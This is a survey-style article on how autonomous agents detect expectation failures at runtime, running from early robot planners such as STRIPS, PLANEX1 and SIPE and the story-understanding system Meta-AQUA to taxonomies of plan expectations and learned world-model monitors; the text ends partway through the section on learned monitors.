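# Runtime monitoring of expectation failures in autonomous agents

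## What is an expectation failure, and why should an agent watch for one?

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a robot, a driverless car or a software assistant, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents often fail outside the conditions they were designed and tested for, and their software often doesn't detect the failure. Runtime monitoring of expectation failures is one defence. When the agent acts, it records an expectation, which is a checkable prediction of what it should observe if all goes well. A monitor that runs alongside the rest of the system compares the expectation with the sensor data. A mismatch is an expectation failure (sometimes called a discrepancy, violation or anomaly), and it gives the agent a reason to stop, call for help or try something else. Researchers first built such monitors for programs that reason with symbols, and now build statistical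 versions for robots that run on neural networks.

### A fence and a satellite

Two mishaps are the standard examples. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) takes the first from the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the US Defense Department's research agency held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. One vehicle ran into a fence it could not detect, so its software kept commanding it forward. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) adds that people eventually had to shut the vehicle down before it burned out its motors. The software lacked the simple expectation that a vehicle driving forward should make forward progress. It could have checked this without detecting the fence, by comparing the vehicle's current position with its position a few seconds earlier.

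Neither paper names the vehicle. The closest match in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) is Team Caltech's, which veered off course at mile 1.3, went through a fence and could not get back through it. Several other vehicles that day would have failed the same check. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farther than any other vehicle before getting stuck on a gravel berm, where, according to Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*, its wheels spun until their rubber melted. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with the engine running, because its software did not apply enough throttle. The fence, berm and hill share few features that a monitor could recognise, but all three left a vehicle standing still when it should have been moving. An alarm would not have freed Sandstorm, but it might have saved the tyres, and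 it might have prompted the Golem Group's software to apply more throttle.

In the second mishap, mission control commanded a satellite, also unnamed, to turn away from Earth and examine a distant star. The turn also pointed its communications dish away from Earth, and the command sequence did not include an instruction to turn back. Controllers could not send the missing instruction because the dish could no longer receive it. They waited months for the satellite's orbit to bring it to where it could receive their signals, and Anderson and his co-authors count it as lost. Nothing on board had broken, and the satellite had done exactly what its commands specified. The problem would have been exposed by a general expectation about the satellite's own operation, that a satellite of this kind receives frequent signals from Earth.

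Spacecraft engineers use that expectation. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a timer on probes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that counts down from a preset value, usually several days. Every command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the software acts as if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands. On Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn, the software first shut off non-essential equipment and put the radio into a known state, then waited 15 hours for controllers to make contact. If they did not, it swapped radio units group by group, with pauses of five to seven hours, until a command arrived. The timer works without identifying the cause of the silence, which might be a failed receiver, a pointing error, radio interference, a fault at the ground antenna or a mistaken command that switched the radio off.

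NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) describes a case similar to the satellite story. In July 2023 a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut contact in both directions. Controllers recovered the probe two weeks later with an especially powerful transmission. If that had failed, Voyager 2 would have realigned its antenna on 15 October, because it is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year. The reset guards against the same mistake but involves no expectation, since it runs on schedule whether or not contact has stopped. In this case it would have come about twelve weeks after the error.

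### Brittleness, competence and change

The fence and the satellite both illustrate brittleness, the tendency of a system to break down in conditions that its makers or its training did not cover. Anderson and Perlis call brittleness "arguably the single most important problem in AI". They use the term for total failure after a small departure from the specification. Schmill, Oates and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, also include a significant loss of performance.

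Competence, the counterpart of brittleness, is the range of conditions in which a system performs as its makers built or trained it to perform. Safety engineers write this range down as the operational design domain, a list of the conditions for which a component is designed, including limits on place, environment and time of day. Such a list is hard to write for a learned component. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Even the people who trained a neural network therefore know the limits of its competence only partly, which is much of the reason for checking its performance while it runs.

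Two terms describe how a system can end up operating outside its competence. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used. Dario and colleagues distinguish shifts in how things look, such as new weather, lighting or sensors, from shifts in what is there, such as a kind of object absent from the training data. A perturbation is any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. Examples include sensors drifting out of calibration, parts wearing and databases becoming corrupted. The two terms overlap, but not every distribution shift is a perturbation. Dusk is a distribution shift for a vision system trained only on daylight, but it is a perturbation only if it affects the system's performance.

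Perturbation tolerance, finally, is the ability to return quickly to the desired or expected level of performance after a perturbation. The definition allows for an initial drop in performance. Schmill and colleagues give the example of someone who has lived only in the desert and suddenly finds themselves in the middle of a skating rink. Their usual gait does not work, and the feedback from their body is wrong for walking, so they become cautious and start to learn how ice behaves. They can do this without any prior concept of ice because they know what walking normally feels like.

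### The object level and the meta-level

Noticing that walking has gone wrong is a different job from walking. The usual terms for this division come from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which watches and adjusts the object level. Monitoring carries information about the state of the task up to the meta-level. Control lets the meta-level start, continue or end an action at the object level, or change the process that produces it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control gives the meta-level no information, so a system with control still needs a separate channel for monitoring.

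The meta-level contains a model of the object level, but not vice versa. In a driverless vehicle, the software that plans a path and steers belongs to the object level, while the rule that driving forward should produce forward progress is part of the meta-level's model. The path planner can work without representing that rule, which is why Schmill and colleagues could design their meta-level as a plug-in for existing systems.

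Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. A monitor that writes an alarm to a log file nobody reads is in that position and would not have helped the vehicle at the fence. Anderson and colleagues therefore tie monitoring to a cycle in which the agent notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. Shakarian (2026) surveys current work in *Toward Artificial Metacognition* and finds the largest advances in signals that detect errors and very little work on control, meaning deciding where a system should direct its effort. He also argues that a detector is best judged together with the response it triggers. One language-model system he cites flags errors with a precision of only 0.488, so more than half of its alarms are false, yet its overall accuracy is 0.877. An alarm in that system leads to a second attempt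 by a more capable model, so a false one wastes little more than some computing.

### Unusual input, low confidence and failed predictions

A monitor can measure how unusual the input looks, check how confident the system is in its output, or wait for the outcome and compare it with a prediction. The literature often conflates these different kinds of evidence.

Detecting unusual input, which the machine-learning literature calls out-of-distribution detection, has the advantage of working before the agent acts, but it is an indirect guide to error. A network may classify an unusual image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues ran experiments on popular datasets and found that very good scores at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores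 does not show which one catches the most mistakes. They proposed judging a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data, the most familiar inputs a classifier can receive, often include examples that the finished classifier gets wrong.

High confidence doesn't guarantee that an agent is right, either. Dario and colleagues list excessive confidence in mistaken predictions among the known weaknesses of neural networks. People can be overconfident too. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they felt sure they would recall it. On the test, they recalled 49% of the items.

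It is also easy to confuse how confident a network is with how unusual its input is. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many detectors meant to detect unusual input instead measure whether the input produces atypical features inside the network or an unconfident prediction. An input from outside the training distribution may produce neither, and such detectors then miss it however well engineers tune them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a case in aviation where a camera image can look valid and the network can return a numerically confident output, although the internal features that should support that output never became active. The paper proposes checking for those features and discarding the output when they are missing. This is a more direct test than a confidence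 score, but it too examines only the system's own workings.

Let f(x) be the system's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. A monitor should raise an alarm when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). Ω(x) is not available while the system is running, so unusualness and confidence are only proxies for this comparison, and both are computed from x and the network alone. An expectation adds evidence from what happens after the agent acts. If f(x) is right and the agent acts on it, certain observations should follow, and when they do not, something is wrong. The cause may be a perception error, a wrong prediction, a worn part or a change in the world, and the mismatch alone does not show which. But it can reveal an error even when the input looked ordinary and the system was confident. This was probably the case with the fence. To a vehicle that could not see it, the way ahead would have looked like open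 ground, and the lack of movement was the only available clue.

This evidence has a price: the agent has to act, and then wait for the world to respond.

### Watching performance or watching the world

Anderson and colleagues argued in 2006 that an agent should monitor its own performance rather than try to track everything around it that might go wrong. The world is too vast, detailed and changeable for anyone to model all of it, and nobody can know in advance which parts will matter. The agent is small by comparison, and its designers know which variables measure its performance. Monitoring those variables will detect any change in the world that affects performance, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring changes that don't.

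The 2006 paper also argues against designing in a remedy for every likely problem, a strategy it says has failed repeatedly and sometimes spectacularly. JPL's probes show that this strategy and monitoring expectations are not so sharply opposed. Their engineers do build in responses to particular faults, and the command-loss timer is itself a product of design. But the timer spares them from listing every way a spacecraft might fall silent. The paper's argument is better read as a claim that designers can describe normal operation far more easily than they can list everything that might disturb it.

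Anderson and colleagues accept that an agent has to observe the results of its actions and may need to investigate further once something has gone wrong. They argue that it can use its expectations to decide where to look, so that it makes a limited search instead of an impossible survey of its surroundings. They also accept that monitors make mistakes. Suppose that over some period a monitor correctly detects D perturbations, with an average benefit of V each, and raises F false alarms, with an average harm of I each. Monitoring then improves performance when D × V > F × I, before counting the computing resources it uses. In a noisy but stable environment, monitoring could easily make an agent's performance worse.

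An agent that monitors only its performance can miss damage that occurs before performance drops. (Some changes also never affect performance because the agent never encounters them.) Morgan gives the example of the Cassini spacecraft. If a valve had failed to close after a routine increase in tank pressure, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth, since signals from Saturn took well over an hour. The cameras and radio could have kept working normally until the tank failed, so a monitor that checked only mission success would not have detected the problem.

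Anderson and colleagues offer a partial answer by defining performance as any measurable aspect of the agent's operation. This includes tank pressure, and an on-board check on it can act at once. But someone must then know beforehand that tank pressure matters, and monitoring performance was appealing because it required little such foresight. How serious this limitation is depends on how quickly harm follows error. A vehicle stuck against a fence has minutes to detect that it is not moving, but a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may get no evidence of its error until impact. In the second case, a warning based on unusual input or low confidence, though unreliable, has the advantage of coming before the collision.

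## Where did the idea come from?

The idea of expectation failure has two origins in AI research. Engineers who built planning robots in the early 1970s needed to know whether each step of a plan had worked. Roger Schank's group at Yale wanted programs to understand stories, and came to think that a program has something to learn when it makes a wrong prediction. In the 1990s, a system called Meta-AQUA combined the two by using a robot planner's methods to repair the knowledge of a story-understanding program.

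### Checking a plan while a robot carries it out

In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was developing such a robot, Shakey. Its planning program, STRIPS, listed, for each action the robot could take, the preconditions (the facts that must be true beforehand), the facts the action should make true and the facts it should make false. STRIPS could use these lists to work out the expected state of the world after each step of a plan.

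Most of those predicted facts have no bearing on the task. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program called PLANEX1 that checked only the relevant ones. It computed a "kernel model" for each point in the plan, working backwards from the end. For a plan of n actions, the final kernel K(n+1) contains the facts that show the task is complete. Each earlier kernel K(i) contains the preconditions of action i, plus everything in K(i+1) that action i does not bring about. If K(i) holds and the actions have their described effects, then carrying out actions i to n will complete the task.

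Before every step, PLANEX1 tested the kernels from last to first and carried out the action that followed the first kernel it could prove. The robot therefore skipped steps whose results were already in place and repeated steps that had not worked. If no kernel held, PLANEX1 called STRIPS to plan a way back to one of them.

Fikes illustrated this with an imagined run. The robot must push three boxes together, but its world model puts box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the omitted box. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the model, and PLANEX1 reissues the same action. The robot then reaches the spot where the model places box 1 but touches nothing. Another picture shows that box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX1 skips the step that would have pushed them together. No kernel holds when the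 robot reaches the closed door, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

PLANEX1 tested its kernels only against the world model. In the example, it recovers because the movement routines check for contact and correct the model. If a box had slid away without any routine detecting it, the kernel would still have passed the test.

Gerald Sussman at MIT looked for the fault in the program instead. His *Progress Report* (1973) describes HACKER, which wrote and debugged programs for stacking toy blocks. Asked for a tower with A on B and B on C, HACKER would write a program that put A on B and then tried to move B. The hand could lift only a clear block, so A would have to come off again. HACKER marked each finished subgoal as protected, and trying to undo one raised an error called a protection violation. HACKER then swapped the two steps and kept the corrected program. The design also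 covered plans that succeeded with unnecessary moves. If a block moved twice in a row, HACKER would investigate afterwards, because the block should have gone to the right place the first time. Sussman had not yet coded this debugging knowledge when he wrote the report. His thesis that August, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented HACKER as a problem solver that improves with practice, adding new procedures to a library.

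SIPE, a planner that David Wilkins built at SRI in the early 1980s, recorded the reasons for each part of a plan. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, divided recovery into four stages: obtain the unexpected facts, find the problems they cause for the rest of the plan, create fixes, and make sure that the fixes do not conflict with what remains. The recorded reasons helped SIPE find these problems. Wilkins (1985), in *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE*, explains that each plan also recorded how long every achieved condition had to last, so SIPE could ignore a condition that failed once it was no longer needed. SIPE also distinguished goals from preconditions. It could achieve a goal again if it came undone, but a precondition that became false invalidated the part of the plan that SIPE had chosen on the assumption that it held.

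SIPE could not detect the unexpected facts itself. A person typed them in, and SIPE assumed that they were correct and that nothing else had gone wrong beyond what it could deduce from them. Wilkins left open how to turn camera pixels into such facts, and said that SIPE coped with many small errors but not with drastic changes. Research on plan repair continues. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, a 2025 comparison of repair methods for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, cites a 2006 result by Fox and colleagues that repairing a plan can be faster than making a new one and can keep more of the original.

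### Stories that depart from the script

Schank's group began with scripts, which are stereotyped sequences of events, such as waiting for a table, sitting down and ordering in a restaurant. A reader or a program can use a script to predict what comes next. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, explain why scripts proved too rigid. Someone whose doctor refuses a credit card will expect the dentist to refuse it too, but a program with separate scripts for doctors and dentists cannot apply the lesson to dentists. In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), Schank therefore proposed smaller units, such as paying a professional, that many event sequences share. In this scheme, memory also stores each failure with the structure that produced the wrong prediction, so that a new failure brings back similar earlier ones.

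A program called ALFRED tested this idea on arguments about economics. It first accepted that $55 billion of credit-card debt was a large sum, then learned that total credit in the economy was $1.23 trillion. Later it failed to anticipate how much petrol a small tax would save. This failure led it to retrieve the credit-card case, and comparing the two could suggest a new rule against judging an amount as large or small without a reference point.

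A program can detect a failure without being able to explain it. An earlier Yale program, IPP, read news stories about terrorism and could flag as exceptional a report that Iraqi officials had shot a gunman after he surrendered, but it could not explain the shooting. It generalised by counting cases, and after reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, it formed the generalisation that bombings there always kill two.

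Schank's *Explanation Patterns* (1986) addressed this with stored explanations that a program can retrieve and adapt. Schank and Leake's example is the racehorse Swale, found dead in his stall in 1984 a few days after a major victory. Their program, also called SWALE, expected a racehorse to race for a few years, then live on a stud farm and die some years later. It classed the death as premature and searched for other deaths of individuals in peak condition. The search retrieved the case of the runner Jim Fixx, who died when jogging overtaxed a hereditary heart defect. Horses don't jog, so the program substituted racing and proposed that Swale had a heart defect too. It then stored a more general pattern about physical exertion. The example shows how a program can form a plausible hypothesis, but the hypothesis was never confirmed because the real cause of Swale's death was never discovered.

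Schank and Leake also argued that a failed expectation needs two explanations, one for what happened and one for why the reasoner expected something else. If a diner has a bad meal at a restaurant that a guidebook recommended, an incompetent chef may explain the meal, but not why the diner expected a good one. The second explanation may be that the guidebook praises every restaurant that advertises in it. Ram (1993) built the same requirement into *AQUA*, a story-understanding program. After a failure, a reasoner has to find out why it held the expectation, which requires a record of its own reasoning.

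### Meta-AQUA

Meta-AQUA, which Cox and Ram (1999) describe in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, keeps such a record. Its object level is a version of AQUA that reads a story and explains the characters' actions. When an explanation fails, its meta-level identifies the faulty knowledge and changes it. Cox and Ram's broad definition of a reasoning failure includes cases where the program should have formed an expectation but did not. They classify the symptoms of failure by whether an expectation existed and whether an outcome occurred.

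| | Expectation formed | No expectation formed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome occurred** | Contradiction: the two differ. Unexpected success: the program expected its reasoning to fail, and it worked. | Impasse: the program tried to find an answer and could not. Surprise: it should have tried, but did not. |
| **No outcome occurred** | False expectation: the expected event never happened, or the problem had no solution. | Nothing to learn from |

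In an impasse or a surprise, the system has made no prediction that an observation could contradict. Meta-AQUA can identify these cases because the story later supplies the correct explanation, which a robot seldom gets.

The same symptom can have many causes, which Cox and Ram set out in a separate table.

| Source of the failure | What can fail | If it is absent | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
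| Knowledge | Domain knowledge | Novel situation | Incorrect domain knowledge |
| Knowledge | Selection of knowledge | Missing association | Erroneous association |
| Goals | Goal generation | Missing goal | Poor goal |
| Goals | Goal selection | Forgotten goal | Poor selection |
| Processes | Processing strategy | Missing behaviour | Flawed behaviour |
| Processes | Strategy selection | Missing heuristic | Flawed heuristic |
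| Environment | Input | Missing input | Noise |
| Environment | Input selection | Missing context | Incorrect context |

The rows about selection cover cases such as forgetting, where the right fact is in memory but the program fails to retrieve it. The working system diagnosed only failures in the two knowledge rows. The table also lists noisy input, the cause closest to a faulty sensor on a robot, but the system did not diagnose it.

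Cox and Ram illustrate the method with a story in which Elvis is bored and asks Lynn to play ball. Lynn fetches a baseball and hits it hard so that it will reach him in left field. Suppose the program's knowledge contains only one reason for hitting, to cause pain, and only living things as targets. A ball is not alive, so the program looks for an explanation and retrieves the only one it has, that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. The story then reveals that she wanted to move it. This is a contradiction because the expected explanation differs from the actual one.

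While reading, Meta-AQUA stores a trace of each decision and the reasons for it. The trace now contains the explanation about pain, the reasons for choosing it and the explanation that replaced it. The program then performs blame assignment, which means finding the cause of the symptom, by searching a library of general patterns of faulty reasoning and fitting one to the trace. Cox and Ram work through this stage in full for another story, in which a police dog barks at a vase containing marijuana, and say the same pattern applies to Lynn. The pattern covers three faults: the concept is too narrow, the situation is new, and memory returned an explanation that did not apply.

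The faults determine what the program should learn. One learning goal is to reconcile the odd event with the concept, so that hitting a ball no longer looks anomalous. Another is to differentiate the two explanations, so that each comes to mind only where it fits. This requires a subgoal, acquiring the new explanation in a general form. Carried over from the dog to the ball, the resulting learning plan has four steps:

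1. Widen the concept of hitting so that its target can be any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation from Lynn and this ball to people who hit things in order to move them.
3. Index the general explanation in memory so that the program can find it.
4. Re-index the old and new explanations against each other, so that a blow to a person suggests an intent to hurt and a blow to a ball suggests an intent to move it.

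The order matters because the second step uses the definition that the first one changes. Meta-AQUA leaves the ordering to Nonlin, an existing planner, which treats each learning algorithm as an action with preconditions and effects. Cox and Ram compare the problem to stacking blocks, where putting A on B too early prevents B from going onto C, as in HACKER's tower. *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox, 1996), the thesis behind the system, gives the example of a lawn mower with a hole in its fuel tank. Refuelling it before welding the hole loses the petrol and may set the machine on fire.

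The program can still learn too narrow a lesson from one example. After the vase story, Meta-AQUA correctly expected police to find drugs when a dog barked at a refrigerator. When a dog barked at a rug, the program reached an impasse. It found no explanation because it had indexed the new one under containers, and a rug is not a container. While storing what looked like a new explanation, the program found the earlier one in memory, merged the two and indexed the result under hiding places.

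### Did the learning help?

Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on 166 stories, containing 4,884 sentences, from the story generator Tale-Spin. The stories formed six sequences, and Meta-AQUA read each sequence once under each of three conditions, starting with the same knowledge each time. In the first condition, it used learning goals and the planner. In the second, it diagnosed its failures as usual but applied the corresponding learning algorithms in random order. In the third, it learned nothing. For each anomalous or interesting event, Meta-AQUA earned one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct.

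| Run | Stories | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 106 | 98 | 43 |
| 3 | 28 | 120 | 102 | 60 |
| 4 | 24 | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 57 | 49 | 27 |
| 6 | 28 | 103 | 66 | 54 |
| Average | 27.7 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |

Across the six runs, learning goals improved the score by an average of 103% over no learning, compared with 66% for random order. The advantage of learning goals over random order ranged from 4 points in run 1 to 37 in run 6. The difference was larger for correct answers alone. In run 4, the program gave 25 correct answers with learning goals, 7 with random order and 1 without learning. It also needed only 8 attempts at learning with learning goals, compared with 26 with random order.

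Cox and Ram's best-known conclusion is that applying learning steps in arbitrary order can be worse than not learning. Their reported evidence is a single story in run 4, where random order scored 6 points and no learning scored 7. But in every complete run, random order did better than no learning. The experiment shows that badly ordered repairs can interfere with one another, but not that they usually leave a system worse off. It also does not separate the benefit of learning goals from the benefit of sensible ordering, because the random condition had neither. A fixed order chosen by a programmer might have done as well.

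All three conditions also used the same failure detector, and Tale-Spin always supplied the correct explanations. The results therefore measure what a program can gain from a failure once it has the correct explanation, but not how reliably it would notice a failure without one.

### From learning afterwards to coping at the time

When Meta-AQUA detects a failure, it stops reading, learns and then resumes the story. The pause does no harm because the story doesn't change in the meantime. Cox and Ram acknowledged that keeping a trace and diagnosing faults take considerable computation, and that in very complex situations it may be better to carry on without finding the exact cause.

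A vehicle stuck against a fence may burn out its motors before it can diagnose the problem. When Anderson, Perlis, Schmill and their colleagues took up expectation failure in the 2000s, they aimed for perturbation tolerance, which an agent can achieve without finding out what went wrong. In their metacognitive loop, learning became one of several possible responses. An agent that finds it is not moving can first try reversing and, once free, work out why its map showed open ground.

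## What exactly should an agent expect?

The vehicle at the fence only needed to expect that driving forward would move it. A robot with a longer plan could check many facts after each step, and the facts it checks determine which failures it can detect. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) classified the choices researchers had made for goal-reasoning agents, which can change their goals as well as their plans. Most of the classification assumes that a designer has listed the preconditions and effects of every action, as in STRIPS. Robots that run on neural networks usually have no such lists, so their monitors have to learn from past runs what to expect.

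### Two beacons and a bridge

Suppose a robot must light beacon 1, drive on and light beacon 2. Its plan has five actions:

1. Light beacon 1.
2. Drive from beacon 1 to a crossroads.
3. Drive from the crossroads to a bridge.
4. Cross the bridge to beacon 2.
5. Light beacon 2.

At the start, the robot is at beacon 1, both beacons are off, the bridge is open and a field beside the road is dry. The robot can light a beacon only when next to it, and can cross the bridge only when the bridge is open. During action 2, beacon 1 goes out behind the robot, the field turns to mud and the bridge ahead closes. The mud is harmless because the robot's route does not cross the field. The robot cannot see any of these changes, but it can check for each of them by radio, though each check uses some resources.

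Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. At the crossroads, the robot checks only that it is at the crossroads, so it drives on. When it reaches the bridge, it detects that the bridge is closed, because action 4 requires an open bridge. It never detects that beacon 1 is off, so if the bridge reopens, it will finish its plan with only one beacon lit.

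State expectations cover everything the robot knows about the world. The robot predicts each state from the one before:

s(i) = (s(i−1) − facts that action i deletes) + facts that action i adds

Action 1 replaces "beacon 1 off" with "beacon 1 lit", and action 2 replaces the robot's old location with the new one. The prediction for the crossroads, s(2), therefore contains five facts: the robot is at the crossroads, beacon 1 is lit, beacon 2 is off, the bridge is open and the field is dry. Three of them are now false. The robot detects all three changes, but it may also stop and replan because of the mud.

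Informed expectations use the same rule but start from an empty set, so they contain only what the robot's own actions have brought about. The idea comes from a 2015 paper by Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila, *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*. (GDA stands for goal-driven autonomy, a design in which a failed expectation can lead an agent to adopt new goals.) After action 1 the set contains "beacon 1 lit", and after action 2 it also contains "robot at the crossroads". The robot detects the dead beacon and ignores the mud. But none of its actions opened the bridge, so the set does not include an open bridge, and the robot discovers that the bridge is not open only when it tries to cross and fails to arrive at beacon 2.

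Goal-regression expectations work backwards from the goal, by the same rule as PLANEX1's kernels:

reg(i−1) = (reg(i) − facts that action i adds) + preconditions of action i

| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| reg(5), the goal | Beacon 1 lit, beacon 2 lit |
| reg(4), before lighting beacon 2 | Beacon 1 lit, robot at beacon 2 |
| reg(3), before crossing | Beacon 1 lit, robot at the bridge, bridge open |
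| reg(2), at the crossroads | Beacon 1 lit, robot at the crossroads, bridge open |

At the crossroads, the robot detects the dead beacon and the closed bridge and ignores the mud. It cannot safely check fewer than three facts, because each is needed for a later action or for the goal.

Regression requires an explicit goal, and some planners don't have one. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a task, such as signalling from two sites, and breaks it into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions. Without the goal, the regressed set at the crossroads would contain only the robot's location and the open bridge, and the robot would fail to notice the dead beacon. Goldilocks expectations replace the missing goal with the informed expectations for the end of the plan, here that both beacons are lit and the robot is at beacon 2. Regressing from these gives the same three facts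 at the crossroads as before. *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains* (Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, 2018) names these expectations after the fairy tale and describes them as the best fit when the goals are unknown.

### Fuel and other numbers

An agent should expect a quantity such as fuel to fall within a range, because nobody can predict it exactly. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe an agent that projects the bounds of this range forward. If the fuel level lies between l and u, and driving a distance d uses f(d), the new bounds are l − f(d) and u − f(d). Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila, in *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*, also allow the consumption to vary.

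Suppose the robot starts with 10 units of fuel, and each drive, including the crossing, uses between 0.9 and 1.1. It should have 8.9 to 9.1 units at the crossroads and 7.8 to 8.2 at the bridge. If it reaches the bridge with 6, it may have a leak. Regression alone would raise no alarm, because the one remaining drive needs at most 1.1 units. The numeric version of Goldilocks expectations checks both the projected and regressed bounds, so it detects when the robot cannot finish the plan and also when it is using more fuel than expected.

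Both kinds of bound have weaknesses. The projected bounds widen with each drive, so a loss of a quarter of a unit, which would be obvious after one drive, could go undetected after three. The regressed bound can be too low because, under the paper's rule, each action's precondition overwrites the requirement carried back from later actions. With two drives left, the robot would check for only 1.1 units, although it might need 2.2.

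### Missed failures, needless replanning and sensing

The next table shows what the robot expects at the crossroads and when it detects each change. The last column gives the number of facts it must check by radio at that point.

| Expectations | Facts checked at the crossroads | Beacon 1 goes out | Mud off the route | Bridge closes | Radio checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Location | Never | Never | On reaching the bridge | 0 |
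| State | Location, both beacons, bridge, field | At the crossroads | At the crossroads | At the crossroads | 4 |
| Informed | Location, beacon 1 | At the crossroads | Never | After failing to cross | 1 |
| Goal regression | Location, beacon 1, bridge | At the crossroads | Never | At the crossroads | 2 |
| Goldilocks | Location, beacon 1, bridge | At the crossroads | Never | At the crossroads | 2 |
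| Numeric bounds on fuel | 8.9 to 9.1 units left | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

Immediate expectations take little work to check, but the robot may treat a goal as complete when it hasn't been met. Checking state expectations misses nothing in this example, but it requires four radio checks and raises an alarm about mud. Regression gives the best result here, but only because the robot knows its goal and its whole plan in advance.

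Muñoz-Avila and colleagues state that regression needs the least sensing of the kinds that guarantee the goals, with informed and Goldilocks expectations between it and state expectations. In the example, however, informed expectations need one radio check and regression needs two. The ranking holds when the robot's own actions have established everything the rest of the plan requires, but here the bridge was already open at the start. Over a longer plan, informed expectations can need more checks than regression. If the robot had opened a gate on its way, informed expectations would require it to keep checking the gate long after driving through. Informed expectations ensure that the goals hold if the robot reaches the end of its plan, but not that it will get there.

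Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) point out in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* that replanning is a reason to prefer informed expectations. If the robot detours through a ford, it no longer needs the bridge and must recompute its regressed conditions, but beacon 1 must stay lit whichever route it takes. Their agents also check the next action's preconditions separately, so with informed expectations they would detect the closed bridge before trying to cross. In one simulated world, checking informed expectations after every fifth action instead of every action reduced sensing from 9.6% to 3.2% of the maximum, though an agent that does this may detect a change up to four actions later.

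An agent can detect some failures earlier if it also checks the conditions of the higher-level tasks in its plan. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a strategy game in which moving a unit out of a region requires only that the unit is there. The larger task that includes this move requires the player to control the region, with no enemy units in it. If an enemy unit arrives, the move's precondition still holds but the task's does not. An agent that checks only single actions would move its unit and discover the problem later.

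Some actions have several possible outcomes, so the agent cannot know in advance which conditions it will need. The 2018 Goldilocks paper weights each condition by the share of possible outcomes that depend on it, and the agent raises an alarm when the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. If the robot had an even chance of ending up on a road without a bridge, the condition that the bridge is open would have a weight of 0.5. The bridge's closure would not raise an alarm under this rule, but it would under the 2019 version, which includes conditions with a weight of exactly 0.5.

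The taxonomy's sixth kind, metacognitive expectations, applies to the agent's own reasoning. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) represents such an expectation as a mental state, the process that follows it and the mental state that should result. For example, an agent that has detected a discrepancy should have an explanation after its explanation process runs. In the paper, a simulated gardener sprays an invasive plant with herbicide, and a native plant next to it dies. The gardener cannot explain the death because its model omits the fact that herbicide spreads. This failure leads it to learn the missing effect.

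### Expectations learned from past runs

A neural-network policy usually produces movements directly from camera images, without stating what each movement should achieve. As a result, a robot in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) that failed to grasp a black bowl kept moving its empty gripper along the path to the plate where the bowl belonged. Checking an immediate expectation, that the gripper holds the bowl after a grasp, would have detected the error.

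A world model can supply an expectation without such a list of effects. It predicts what should come next from recent observations and the action the policy has chosen. After the robot acts, the monitor compares the prediction with the new observation. Engineers have to decide what to compare, and any choice will leave some failures undetected.

The most direct choice is to compare the predicted and actual images pixel by pixel. This gives every pixel the same weight, regardless of its importance to the task. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 10-by-10-pixel object covers 0.2% of the area. Dropping it might change the average error less than a shadow moving across the table, so the monitor could easily miss the drop and raise false alarms when the lighting changes.

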